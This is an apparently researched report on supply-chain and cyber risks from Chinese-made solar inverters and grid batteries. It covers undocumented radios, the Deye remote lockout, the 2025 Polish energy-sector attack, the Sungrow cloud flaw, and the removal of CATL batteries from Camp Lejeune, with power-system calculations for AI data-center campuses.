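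On August 20, 2025, the US Federal Highway Administration appeared to confirm the radios in a four-page note about the inverters and batteries that power road signs, traffic cameras and vehicle chargers. The agency described "undocumented cellular radios" in certain foreign-made inverters and battery management systems, according to *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025), a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE. The agency also warned of simultaneous outages and data theft but did not say where the products came from.

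This went further than the May story, in which only the batteries had cellular radios. The highway officials may have had information of their own, since they referred to federal and state-level reporting. But when Reuters asked, the Department of Transportation said the note "summarises public and unclassified reporting", and the best-known public report was the one from May. The note may just repeat the same two sources with slight errors. It can't count as a second discovery until someone explains what the state-level reporting was.

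Uri Sadot, who runs the solar security firm SolarDefend, told pv magazine that the note did not make clear which equipment was suspect or whether anyone had found anything. He pointed out that nobody had published a well-documented teardown of an inverter with an illicit radio, and concluded that "the burden of proof has not yet been met". Sadot does not dismiss the danger, however. In the original Reuters story, when he worked for the Israeli inverter maker SolarEdge, he warned of "catastrophic implications" if someone misused enough home inverters at once.

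Sadot also doubted that a manufacturer would need a hidden radio. Makers can already service home and small commercial inverters over the internet, and few American or European rules restrict this. By contrast, according to Sadot, Chinese regulations from 2019 require a Chinese-controlled entity to manage any remotely controllable inverters that foreign companies install on China's grid.

His argument is weaker for large sites. If a utility or AI campus blocks the maker's ordinary, documented connection, a hidden radio would give a hostile maker access it otherwise lacks.

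### The inspection of about 30 inverters

DOE gave its analysis, dated January 20, 2026, to some companies in the energy industry but did not publish it. pv magazine and a Reuters reporter, Groom, each saw a copy. The department's national laboratories had inspected about 30 inverters and found two whose communications differed from the official documentation. They judged both differences "non-malicious and non-intentional". The department reported "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality in inverters examined".

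That statement covers only wireless functions in inverters. It leaves out anything someone could do over a cable or through an ordinary software update, as well as the cellular radios that Reuters' source described, which were in batteries. "No definitive evidence" also does not rule out suggestive but inconclusive evidence. Groom's opening line, that officials found no evidence of malicious equipment, is slightly stronger than the sentence it summarizes.

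An unlisted radio can get into an inverter without anyone meaning harm, because it is often cheaper to build one circuit board for many customers than a different board for each. One buyer wants Wi-Fi, another wants a cellular link for a remote site, and a utility may want only a cable. The manufacturer orders one large batch of a board that supports all three, then uses software to switch off whatever a customer did not ask for. DOE noted that the "as built" papers delivered with a product often list only the features that are switched on. An engineer who opens the cabinet then finds a radio that the papers omit. Christensen suggested this explanation for the Danish boards.

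A factory might also replace a discontinued chip with a newer one that happens to include Bluetooth, without updating the manual. Or the company named on the cabinet may not have built the equipment inside. Idaho National Laboratory's *Battery Energy Storage Systems Report* (2024), written for DOE, mentions both poor documentation and the sale of one maker's product under another's brand in its discussion of vulnerabilities.

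A radio installed for an innocent reason can still be dangerous, because the maker, or someone who had broken into the maker's systems, could later switch it on with a firmware update. An owner who doesn't know about the radio would not be watching for its signal. DOE therefore advised owners to find out what their inverters can do and disable the functions they don't need.

DOE considered it unlikely that one compromised inverter would affect the whole grid. Coordinated manipulation at many sites could do more damage, but would be harder to carry out. Coordination may be easier at a single campus. If its battery plant uses a few dozen large inverters of the same model, an attacker who can control one of them may be able to control them all.

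### How much a sample of 30 can rule out

Suppose that the 30 inverters were a random sample of the Chinese inverters in the United States, and that the inspectors would have recognized any malicious device. If a share p of all these inverters is bad, the chance that one drawn at random is clean is 1 − p. The chance that all 30 are clean is (1 − p)^30. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

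(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Based on the sample alone, as many as 9.5% of the inverters could be bad. If the true share were 1%, the laboratories would still have had a 74% chance of finding no bad ones.

This limit is too high to rule out a serious attack, since by the European figures above, control of 1.5 to 2% of capacity might be enough. Those figures don't transfer directly to the United States, partly because Huawei, the world's largest inverter supplier, left the American market in 2019. Still, as a rough guide, the laboratories would have to find 199 inverters clean to bring the upper limit below 1.5%, and almost 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

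Two of the 30 inverters (6.7%) didn't match their documentation, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 22%. If the true share is in that range, experts who take inverters apart for a living will regularly find undocumented communication functions, even if no manufacturer has ever planted one.

These figures all assume a random sample, but the laboratories' sample probably wasn't random. Neither pv magazine nor Groom describes how the laboratories chose the inverters. If they chose the models they most suspected, including those behind the Reuters story, the clean result is more reassuring than the 9.5% limit implies. It is less reassuring if they bought new units on the open market or tested units that manufacturers supplied. A saboteur with a particular target, such as a military base or an AI campus, would be more likely to alter one shipment than a whole production run, and a sample of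 the general market would almost certainly miss that shipment.

Several of the inverters may also have been the same model. A manufacturer that designs a hidden radio into a product will put it in every unit, so testing a second unit of the same model adds little information. If the 30 inverters came from only ten models, the calculation should use ten instead of 30, and the upper limit on the share of bad models rises to 26%.

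The inspectors may also not have recognized every malicious function. They could see an extra chip once the cover was off, but a scanner can't detect a radio while it stays silent, waiting for a certain date or a coded signal. A harmful function may not even need an extra part, because a few lines of firmware could misuse a radio listed in the documentation. To find those lines, inspectors would have to analyze the firmware, and the next update could make their analysis obsolete. If an inspection catches only half of all malicious functions, the upper limit doubles to 19%.

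The sample can't rule out that as many as one inverter in ten is bad, but that is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the other evidence points to a much lower number. No government or company has publicly identified an inverter with a malicious radio. The German broadcaster DW reported in 2026 that there was no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

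### Whether both reports can be true

The Reuters and national laboratory reports on inverters are probably both true. Reuters' sources said that experts had found undocumented communication devices in some inverters, and the laboratories found two inverters whose communications did not match their documentation. These could be the same inverters, since the laboratories do the kind of security testing that the sources described. The reports differ on what the devices were for. The source who spoke of a way to destroy the grid may have mistaken a capability for a plan. Or the source may have known something that DOE left out of a document meant for industry, but no public evidence supports that.

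Despite the clean result, the Federal Communications Commission imposed new restrictions in July 2026 by adding foreign-produced inverters to its list of security threats (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*).

The batteries are harder to judge because DOE's published conclusion doesn't cover them. The best clue to what the experts may have found is a report from Idaho National Laboratory. According to the report, battery makers, especially cell manufacturers, commonly collect data from the batteries they have sold to spot early signs of failure. The batteries have to send this data outside the firewall of the utility or integrator (the company that assembles the complete system). The laboratory found that these communication links are "poorly documented" in most installations.

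An engineer who opened such a battery and compared it with its documentation could accurately report finding an undocumented device that bypasses the firewall. The laboratory doesn't say that these links use cellular radios, but a radio would be an obvious way to build such a link. The report is dated November 1, 2024, which falls within the nine months that Reuters' source described. Some large non-Chinese vendors also monitor batteries this way. The laboratory names Tesla, Fluence and FlexGen, and considers the risk lower where the vendor keeps monitoring separate from control.

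If the monitoring link passes through a device that lets data out and nothing in, the only risk is data collection. The maker, or anyone who breaks into its network, could sabotage the equipment through a link that also reaches the controls. The weaknesses the laboratory lists include quality-monitoring links that connect directly to offshore sites and are not separate from the controls.

Buyers often cannot check which kind they have. Suppliers of inverters and battery management systems frequently forbid the integrator by contract to inspect or reverse-engineer components, even when the equipment comes through American companies.

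The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) drew a stronger conclusion from the same report. In its *Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026), FRA told railroads that a DOE report had "corroborated" the news of unexplained devices in Chinese inverters and batteries, and cited the Idaho document. The passage on monitoring supports a weaker claim, that poorly documented links to battery makers exist. FRA issued the alert on January 29, 2026, nine days after the date on DOE's inverter analysis, but did not mention that analysis and may not have seen it.

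A similar case at American ports is better documented than any involving inverters. In 2024 Republican members of two House committees published a year-long investigation of cargo cranes from ZPMC, a Shanghai manufacturer. Nextgov's *Chinese-made cargo equipment enables cyber, espionage risks in US ports* describes modems in the cranes that were not in any existing contract. Port technicians knew about the modems and believed they were for diagnostics, but the ports had declined the mobile diagnostic service when they bought the cranes. The committees warned that someone could use the modems to gather data, get around firewalls and interfere with port operations. ZPMC denied installing them.

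The investigators also heard that ZPMC pressed ports to allow remote access. Customers who wanted a low price or a good warranty found it hard to refuse. Similar commercial pressure could lead to remote access to batteries, since their makers also have an interest in monitoring how their products perform under warranty.

If a crane has a modem for a service that the customer declined, the factory may build every crane the same way, or the manufacturer may want access anyway. The hardware looks the same in both cases. If the modem uses a mobile network, the carrier's records could help indicate which explanation is right, because they would show whether the modem had an active account, when it connected and how much data it sent. Nobody has published such records for the batteries that Reuters' source described.

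## The remote lockout of Deye inverters in 2024 and the attack on Polish plants in 2025

On November 15, 2024, home inverters made by Deye, a manufacturer in Ningbo, China, began to shut down in the United States and several other countries. Six months later, Reuters reported undocumented communication devices in Chinese inverters. The Deye shutdown did not require such devices, because Deye had built in a check that could stop the inverters, and many of them were online. In December 2025, hackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 energy sites in Poland. None of the equipment makers that Polish investigators named is Chinese.

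### The Deye lockout

Owners found that their inverters had stopped supplying power and were displaying a message. *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the German IT blog BornCity, includes a photograph of a notice that the inverter was not permitted in those three countries, with a contact for each. Owners in Canada, Puerto Rico, Panama and Costa Rica also reported inverters that had stopped working.

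The cause appears to have been a dispute over sales territory. Deye builds inverters for Sol-Ark, an American company that sells them under its own name. BornCity, relying on a solar blogger, writes that Sol-Ark had held exclusive sales rights in the US since 2018, that other companies sold Deye-branded inverters in the US anyway, and that Sol-Ark went to court to enforce its rights. Four days after the shutdown, two competitors, EG4 Electronics (2024) and Luxpowertek, said in a joint statement that messages on the inverters referred to exclusivity agreements.

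Deye gave a different reason. According to *Photovoltaics*, a report by the German technology news site heise online, the company said its contracts forbid distributors from selling models in the United States that lack certification from UL, an American safety-testing body. Its inverters regularly check whether they are authorized, and a failed check automatically brings up the message. Deye said it had "not remotely controlled or affected the devices in any way". Sol-Ark told heise online that the inverters were not its brand and that it had no control over what Deye did.

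Reuters' sources said the inverters had been disabled from China, according to Utility Dive. That contradicts Deye's denial, but perhaps less than it seems to, because Deye could call the shutdown automatic even if a person had triggered it. If the inverters check their authorization against a list on Deye's server, an employee who edits the list can stop inverters on another continent without sending them a command. If they check it against a rule in their firmware, an update can change the rule. Many inverters stopped at about the same time, which suggests that somebody changed a list or a rule, because an unchanged check would have stopped each inverter soon after installation. BornCity also infers from Sol-Ark's statement that Deye inverters without an internet connection kept working.

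Sol-Ark's inverters contain Deye hardware and software, but the blogger told BornCity that none of them shut down and that nothing indicated Deye could disable them. Sol-Ark says it manages and updates them through its own platform. If so, two inverters from the same manufacturer can carry different risks depending on who runs the service they connect to. But Deye may have been able to reach the Sol-Ark units and had no reason to.

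Nobody has published an independent count of the inverters that stopped. Deye said "a few" did, all in the United States, but the reports from Canada and Central America contradict its claim about location.

Information on how service returned is also scarce. Sol-Ark offered affected households equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year, so they would have had to pay to replace hardware that wasn't broken. Deye told owners to contact their seller or Deye itself. In a comment on the BornCity post, a German with a house in Costa Rica described waiting 16 days for an unlock code, without power or running water. The owner then found different firmware on the inverter and needed Deye's help again to update it. If that is accurate, someone had changed the inverter's firmware as well as locking it, but an owner could easily be wrong about which version was there before.

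None of these accounts indicates that the Chinese government was involved. The case shows that a manufacturer's authorization system can disable working equipment abroad, and that a commercial dispute is enough of a motive.

### What the hackers damaged in Poland

On December 29, 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

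The hackers attacked the substations that connect the farms to the distribution grid. They entered through firewalls that required only a password for remote logins from the internet, and found many devices inside still using default passwords. They disabled the remote terminal units, the controllers that grid operators use to monitor and command a site, in most cases by loading corrupted firmware. They also disabled protective relays in two cases, erased data on some operators' computers, and reset communication devices so that staff could not easily reconnect to those devices.

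The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska warns that the hackers had enough access to interrupt generation. Even if they had stopped all 30 farms, the Polish grid would have remained stable under that day's conditions.

At the large CHP plant, the hackers had spent months inside the computer network and stolen information about its operations. Their attempt to erase its computers mostly failed. Security software detected the erasing program and halted it on more than 100 machines where it had already started.

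The hackers did temporarily shut down the steam turbine and water treatment system at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026. They reached the plant from one of the wind farms, where a cellular router connected to a private mobile network that the distribution company used to communicate with remote sites. Any device on that network could contact any other, including a controller at the heating plant that had a cellular modem and a default password.

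The hackers explored the plant's network for a week before they stopped the industrial controllers and locked them with a password. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so staff first assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. Staff began the recovery work while the hackers were still in the network.

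The hackers bypassed the firewall through that modem, which is what people fear an undocumented radio would allow. But the modem was a known part with a legitimate purpose, so an inspector looking for hidden components would have passed it.

Neither report discusses national origin. The makers they name include Fortinet (American), Hitachi (Japanese), Mikronika (Polish), Moxa (Taiwanese), Teltonika (Lithuanian), and WAGO and Siemens (both German). The reports do not say where the equipment was assembled, but it would have made little difference to an attack that relied on unchanged passwords and exposed logins. Some of the Hitachi controllers could check that new firmware was genuine, and nobody had switched that feature on. (A known flaw would have let the hackers bypass it anyway.)

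CERT Polska attributes the attack to a group that analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service, because the servers and routers used in the attack overlap with that group's. The security firms ESET and Dragos attribute it, with moderate confidence, to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure showed that Chinese state hackers do not need Chinese hardware either.

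### The maker's channel and the intruder's

Owners need different defenses against a manufacturer than against an intruder. Deye did not have to break into anything. A manufacturer typically runs the server that its equipment accepts commands from, knows which units are connected, and can send them new firmware. Strong passwords don't keep out a manufacturer that is already an authorized user, so an owner who distrusts it has to cut or filter the connection. An intruder depends on somebody's mistake, and the owner can correct many of those mistakes without replacing equipment.

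The country of origin matters mainly when the threat comes from the manufacturer, because it determines which government can give the company orders. The European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC) lobbies for European companies that compete with Chinese ones. Its *Proposals for the EU energy security on supply of PV inverters* (2024) concedes that the risk of a security breach does not depend on the manufacturer's country, but treats control from outside the European Union as a separate danger. The paper lists shutdown, battery charging and discharging, frequency settings and export limits among the things manufacturers can control remotely. The US determination in the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) likewise lists both foreign firms turning inverters off and exploitation through a cyberattack.

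Spanish inverter makers can also shut down their equipment remotely, pv magazine reported, though an industry representative said they do so only with the client's permission. He added that firmware updates do not always have to be certified, even when the original equipment was.

A manufacturer that abuses its access is also easier to identify than an intruder. Owners knew within days that the lockout involved Deye, whose name was on the inverters, while investigators of the Polish attack still disagree about who was responsible. Exposure would badly hurt Chinese exports, so Beijing might save manufacturers' access for a war or a severe crisis. An intruder may be willing to act sooner because it can hope to escape blame.

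The distinction weakens when an intruder takes over the manufacturer's channel. In 2026 Marlon Starkloff of the security firm Jakkaru found a login flaw in the cloud service of Sungrow, one of the two largest inverter makers. Jendrischik (2026) reports in *Sungrow-Cloud* that the flaw let Starkloff into accounts without a password, first those of customers and installers and eventually those of Sungrow's own administrators. An administrator could start and stop every connected inverter and battery in a region or load new firmware onto them.

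Sungrow fixed the flaw in its cloud within a day of Starkloff's report and said its findings showed no one else had used it. It did not answer when asked whether it had informed customers and authorities. Starkloff had used the flaw to enter the management accounts of installers including the German company 1Komma5°. A year earlier, 1Komma5° had told Reuters, in a story carried by TechCentral, that it avoided inverters from Huawei, another Chinese manufacturer, because of the brand's association with security risks.

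### How much power an attacker would need to control

A home inverter handles perhaps 10 kilowatts, too little for its loss to noticeably affect a grid. Shutting off a million of them at full output would remove 10 GW at once. When generation drops below demand on an AC grid, the frequency falls because the spinning generators slow down as they give up stored energy to cover the gap. Operators keep reserves to stop the fall, and on the continental European grid these cover a sudden loss of 3 GW, according to Jendrischik. If the frequency falls too far, automatic systems disconnect customers to save the rest of the grid.

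Christoph Podewils, ESMC's secretary general, estimates in DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) that losing about 10 GW would be enough to cause major disruption in Europe. The article gives no model, season or time of day for the estimate. The figure makes sense only if the inverters are delivering 10 GW at the time and all of it disappears within seconds, before operators can bring in replacement power. An attacker who controlled 10 GW of solar inverter capacity might be able to remove only 2 or 3 GW on a cloudy afternoon, and nothing at night. When panels produce half their maximum, an attacker would need to control about 20 GW, roughly a tenth of Europe's Chinese-made inverter capacity.

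ESMC's own slides give a lower estimate of the minimum needed to destabilize the EU grid, 3 GW, citing a report by the trade association SolarPower Europe and the consultancy DNV. In PV Tech's more cautious account, the report found that an attack on 3 GW could have "significant implications". The figure matches the size of the reserve, which suggests that it marks the point where the planned safety margin runs out. Whether a larger loss caused a blackout would depend on the weather, power flows between countries and how the remaining generators responded.

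Bart Groothuis, a member of the European Parliament, used an even lower figure. In *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* (2025), he argued that Chinese vendors could shut down Europe's grid because Spain's had collapsed after losing 2.2 GW. But voltages on Spain's grid were already rising out of control that day, so 2.2 GW is not a general threshold.

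Starkloff's access exceeded all these figures. About 470,000 European systems were connected to the Sungrow cloud, and a screenshot from late August showed them producing 17.59 GW, nearly six times the reserve. It is unknown whether a stop command would have reached them all within seconds. A loss spread over half an hour would be much easier to manage.

The number of devices can be a misleading guide to the danger. In April 2026 Jakkaru disclosed a flaw that allowed attackers to simultaneously shut down small inverters from the Chinese company AP Systems, about 100,000 of which were reachable online, according to pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026). At roughly 800 watts each, they add up to 80 MW, about the output of one mid-sized gas turbine. AP Systems has since fixed the flaw.

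### A campus with a few large machines

An AI campus that generates its own power has no such safety in numbers. Suppose that a campus cut off from the grid has five 100 MW gas turbines, each delivering 80 MW to a total load of 400 MW. A single false shutdown command would remove a fifth of its supply. In the first moments after a loss, the frequency falls at a rate of about

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

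where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power and S the combined rating of the generators still running. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in a generator's rotation could supply its full rated output, and 4 seconds is a reasonable round figure. Losing one turbine gives 60 × 80 / (2 × 4 × 400), or 1.5 hertz per second. For comparison, losing 10 GW in Europe with 200 GW of spinning generators left would give 50 × 10 / (2 × 4 × 200), or about 0.3 hertz per second.

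By this measure, one turbine's failure would disturb the campus about five times as fast as Podewils's 10 GW would disturb Europe. The other four turbines have enough spare capacity to cover the loss, but they can't increase their output instantly. Until they do, the campus must rely on its batteries or drop some of its computing load. If the same command reaches two turbines, the remaining three can't carry the full load.

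The attack on the smaller Polish heating plant is a closer precedent for this than the solar cases. The hackers halted a turbine there and interrupted generation by stopping a few controllers, although their attacks on 30 wind and solar farms did not affect the national grid.

A campus, however, is easier to defend than a scattered fleet of home inverters because its owner can list every controller, keep tested backups and have engineers on site around the clock. The Polish plant recovered quickly because its staff were on site and had copies of the control programs. Those copies might not have helped if the manufacturer had locked the controllers, since the restored equipment could still have needed the manufacturer's authorization to run.

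A lockout like Deye's could therefore be a serious problem for a campus whose battery inverters set the voltage and frequency for everything else. It might happen without a hostile government's involvement, because developers who cannot wait for new equipment may buy from resellers, and a manufacturer could treat those units as unauthorized, as Deye did. Blocking the internet connection would stop a lockout sent through the manufacturer's server, but some inverters might be designed to shut down when they can't reach that server, so the owner needs to know which design it has before the campus depends on the equipment.

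## The Chinese batteries removed from Camp Lejeune

In December 2023, Duke Energy, one of the largest electric utilities in the United States, disconnected a battery system at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. The system had run for about eight months, and nobody had reported a malfunction or intrusion. Members of Congress objected to the manufacturer of its batteries, Contemporary Amperex Technology (CATL) of China, the world's largest maker of lithium-ion batteries.

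Duke Energy (2023) announced the project as an 11 MW system storing 11 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough to run at full output for one hour. It covered about an acre of leased land inside the base, beside a 13 MW solar farm. The cells were lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a lithium-ion type that costs less and resists overheating better than the main alternative. EnergyTech's *Duke Energy puts 11-MW Battery System to work on NC Military site* (2023) reported the project on March 31, and MCB Camp Lejeune, the base's press office, dates the ribbon cutting to April 13.

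Duke did not mention CATL or the cost in its announcement. Some accounts, including Pollard's (2023) *Amid Security Concerns of Lawmakers, Chinese-Made Battery Installation Removed From Marine Base*, mention a $22 million contract. That money was for a separate microgrid with gas generation and a 5.4 MW battery, according to *Duke Energy Receives Funding to Develop Microgrid*, an article from EEI, the utilities' trade association. In February 2024, the base still expected to break ground on the microgrid that spring (MCB Camp Lejeune, 2024), so the microgrid's battery can't have been the one Duke disconnected.

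### The objections and the removal

In October 2023, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had warned that malware in CATL's large storage stations could threaten the control systems of the American grid (FDD 2023). On December 1, 27 members of Congress, all but one of them Republicans, repeated the warning in a letter to the defense secretary. Rubio and Gallagher (2023), who led the group, also objected to CATL's closeness to the Chinese Communist Party and to the presence of its batteries on a base that trains Marines for a possible war with China.

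The lawmakers wrote that China's record of espionage "leaves little room for doubt" that CATL products were a threat on any base. But they also asked whether the Pentagon had analyzed the system's vulnerabilities and whether the batteries needed a data connection to CATL's servers in China, and without those answers they could not know whether their conclusion was right.

Duke disconnected the batteries on the day of the letter. On Monday, December 4, Congressman Greg Murphy said Duke had assured him that they went offline the previous Friday (Office of Congressman Greg Murphy, *Murphy Meets with Duke Energy on Chinese Batteries Used at Camp Lejeune*, 2023). Duke confirmed the disconnection to Reuters two days later (Martina, 2023).

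In January 2024 Duke sent at least five executives to meet the staff of the House committee on China. *Duke Energy to remove Chinese battery giant CATL from Marine Corps Base* (Martina, 2024) reports that the executives said they were confident in the batteries' security and disclosed that Duke had been considering CATL for about two dozen other projects. By February 9 Duke had decided to retire the system and replace it with one from an American or allied supplier.

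Duke also said that by 2027 it would stop "specifying" CATL storage technology. Batteries International's *Duke Energy to 'phase out CATL from supply chain'* (2024) quotes a statement in which the committee's leaders described a broader promise, to phase CATL out of the supply chain entirely. The difference matters because a person familiar with Camp Lejeune told Martina that Duke had bought the batteries there through third parties. A utility that stops specifying CATL can still receive CATL cells inside another company's product, unless its contract forbids them.

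Rubio and Moolenaar (2024) wrote on August 28 that the battery had been removed earlier that year. By then Congress had barred the Pentagon from buying batteries from CATL and several other Chinese companies, starting in 2027. In January 2025 the Pentagon added CATL to its list of Chinese military companies without explaining why, according to Fortune (2025).

### What the battery was connected to

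Duke told Reuters that the batteries "were not connected in any way to Camp Lejeune's network". Energy-Storage.news' *CATL battery storage unit disconnected at Marine Corps installation* reports that they were connected to Duke's own system, behind what a spokesperson called robust safeguards. If Duke's account is right, an intruder could not have used the batteries' ordinary connections to get into the Marines' computers. Duke's statement doesn't rule out an intruder reaching Duke's computers, or a link from the batteries to CATL.

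The base did not depend on the battery. The battery and the solar farm fed a Duke substation that served the utility's customers across the region, and Duke said only that future work might let them support the base in an outage. A hostile shutdown would have deprived Duke of 11 MW, too little to disrupt a regional grid. Readings from the battery would have shown when Duke charged and discharged it, but probably not how much electricity the Marines were using.

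CATL called the accusations "false and misleading". It said the storage products it sold in the United States contained only "passive" devices without communication interfaces, and that it could neither control them nor collect data from them. It added that other companies, called system integrators, connect its batteries to the grid. In August 2024, after Rubio and Moolenaar's letter, CATL said, according to Global Times, that its products were no more of a threat to national security "than a brick".

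### The layers of a battery system

The comparison with a brick is reasonable for a cell, at least as far as hacking goes, because a cell has no processor or receiver. An LFP cell supplies about 3.2 volts, so a manufacturer might wire 400 of them in series to get 1,280 volts. The current through them depends on the equipment at the ends of the string.

The first part of that equipment is the battery management system, which monitors the cells. If a reading leaves the safe range, the system opens a contactor, a heavy switch that disconnects the string. It also has to send the inverters limits on how much current the cells can safely accept or deliver, so it needs a way to communicate with them.

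The inverters control how much power flows in or out. A site controller divides the work among them, following a schedule or responding to the grid. Many operators also use a cloud service to set schedules, watch for faults and distribute software updates.

| Layer | Can take commands | What a hostile command could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | No | Nothing directly |
| Battery management system | Yes, through settings and firmware | Disconnect healthy cells or conceal unsafe ones |
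| Inverters | Yes | Stop the power or make it swing |
| Site controller | Yes | Misdirect every inverter on the site |
| Cloud service | Yes, and it can pass them on | Misdirect many sites at once |

CATL's defense is harder to accept for its larger products. Energy-Storage.news reports that the company's American products range from single cells to complete containers. A container of lithium-ion cells needs a management system to operate safely, and a management system is not passive. Integrators may supply that system, or CATL may have meant only that its electronics have no connection outside the site.

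Duke, CATL and the lawmakers did not say in their public statements who made the management system, inverters and site controller at Camp Lejeune. Knowing that would help more in judging the risk of sabotage than knowing who made the cells. CATL's claim that it collects no data also needs checking at each site, because Idaho National Laboratory later found that battery makers commonly collect data through poorly documented links.

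Battery cells can be dangerous without being hacked. Rubio and Gallagher wrote that Beijing dropped a government safety test after a rival found that the test made CATL cells explode. A defective cell can short-circuit internally and overheat its neighbors, although LFP cells are less prone to this than other common types. A buyer can test for such manufacturing defects, and an enemy couldn't use one to start a fire at a chosen moment by sending a command to the cell.

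An attacker might start a battery fire by making the inverters overcharge the cells while the battery management system reports normal readings and keeps the contactors closed. Both the inverters and the management system would have to fail. Even then, a separate voltage cutoff, hard-wired to the contactors and with no firmware to alter, would stop the charging.

Many people in the industry told Reuters that the cells are not a serious security concern. Security experts worry about the communications equipment, which a hacker could use to send repeated surges and cuts in current into the grid. Replacing Chinese cells while keeping the same control equipment would therefore do little to prevent sabotage. In *Trump emergency order casts uncertainty over grid battery growth*, St. John reports that Keith Martin, an energy lawyer, suggested buying the "dumb" equipment from China and its "brains"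 from the United States or another country that the 2026 order doesn't target. St. John notes that some battery makers make their control systems difficult to replace.

### Why AI campuses buy batteries

All the energy stored in the Camp Lejeune batteries would run a 400 MW AI campus for 99 seconds, long enough for backup generators to start. Data centers have traditionally used batteries to cover this gap. Lead-acid batteries, rather than lithium-ion, meet about 90% of American demand for these uninterruptible power supply (UPS) batteries, according to *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, a paper from the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for domestic manufacturing. Lead-acid batteries have a Chinese supply problem too, because they need antimony, and China has restricted, and at one point banned, exports of the metal to the United States.

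Campus owners buy the larger lithium-ion systems partly to get connected to the grid sooner. A utility may not have enough capacity to supply a new campus during the few hours a year when demand peaks. It can still connect the campus early if the owner agrees to draw less power during those hours. If a 400 MW campus has to reduce its draw by 100 MW for four hours, a 100 MW battery storing 400 MWh can make up the difference, ignoring losses, so the computers keep running at full power.

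Batteries can also smooth the rapid power swings of AI training. Suppose the same campus draws 400 MW for five seconds while its processors compute, then 250 MW for five seconds while they exchange results, and so on. The average is 325 MW. A battery that supplies 75 MW during the high periods and absorbs 75 MW during the low ones keeps the draw from the grid steady at 325 MW. Each time it discharges, it delivers only

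75 MW × 5 s ÷ 3,600 s/h ≈ 0.1 MWh

Smoothing therefore takes little stored energy, but the inverters have to respond quickly and at the right time. If someone altered the timing so that the battery charged during the high periods and discharged during the low ones, the draw from the grid would swing between 475 and 175 MW, twice the swing the battery was installed to remove. This could also push the campus above its 400 MW connection limit, and protective relays might then disconnect the whole site. An attacker could do this without switching off the battery or damaging its cells.

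### Standby and continuous use

A battery that only stands by for emergencies can fail without stopping any computers, as long as the grid stays up. Suppose the battery is out of service for 10 hours a year and the grid for 5, at random and independently. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the expected overlap is

10 × 5 / 8,760 ≈ 0.006 hours

or about 20 seconds a year. If the campus needs the battery all the time, all 10 hours matter. A saboteur doesn't act at random and could wait for a storm, or attack the grid connection as well. But against a standby battery the saboteur still needs a second failure at the same moment, whereas an attack on a battery in continuous use takes effect immediately.

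A fault or malicious setting in a standby battery can go unnoticed for months, until the campus needs the battery, whereas operators would notice within seconds if a battery stopped smoothing the load. Regular tests under load can find many of these faults, but they may miss a function set to activate on a certain date.

Continuous use also makes a battery more disruptive to disconnect as a precaution. Duke could disconnect its battery the day Congress complained because neither the base nor the grid relied on it. An AI campus owner who did the same might have to cut computing at peak hours to honor the agreement with the utility, or stop training jobs whose power swings the grid can't tolerate.

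Constant cycling also wears out the cells. If the training job in the example ran all day, the battery would discharge about 900 MWh, more than twice its capacity. Shallow cycles do less damage than deep ones, so this wouldn't age the cells as fast as two full discharges a day. But the owner would probably need replacements sooner than if the battery were kept on standby, and would be more exposed to a cutoff of Chinese supply.

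### Dependence on Chinese cells

China supplied 59% of American lithium-ion battery imports by value in 2025, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, down from a peak of 71% in 2023. Rystad Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026) puts the share at 50% for the 12 months to June 2026. South Korea came next with 15%, then Japan with 13%. These figures also include car batteries. St. John reports that China makes roughly three-fifths of the lithium-ion batteries in use in grid installations.

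The dependence is greater further up the supply chain. China makes 99% of the world's LFP cathode material, the powder in the positive electrode, and more than 98% of LFP cells. By early 2026, American factories could assemble about 70 gigawatt-hours of complete storage systems a year but make only 20 gigawatt-hours of cells. Even American-made cells usually contain Chinese cathode material. That material can't carry malware, so the only risk is to supply.

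China could also restrict the expertise needed to build a rival industry. In July 2025 its commerce ministry limited exports of the technology for making LFP cathode material, but not of the material itself. Ford is converting a battery plant in Kentucky to make LFP cells for grid storage under a license from CATL. Those cells will be American-made, but it isn't clear from the license who will control the systems that contain them.

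American-branded batteries can contain Chinese cells. Tesla is the only non-Chinese company among the five largest makers of storage systems, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses Tesla's Megapack batteries at its Memphis campus. Tesla has bought Megapack cells from the Chinese company CATL, but South Korea's LG Energy Solution now also makes cells in Michigan for Tesla's storage business. The Memphis batteries could therefore contain Chinese cells, though Tesla's software would run them either way.

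FlexGen, an American integrator, agreed to buy 10 gigawatt-hours of batteries from CATL, according to Energy-Storage.news. To know what it has bought, an AI company would need the cell maker's name and the serial numbers from its supplier, and a separate list of everyone who can log in to the controls.

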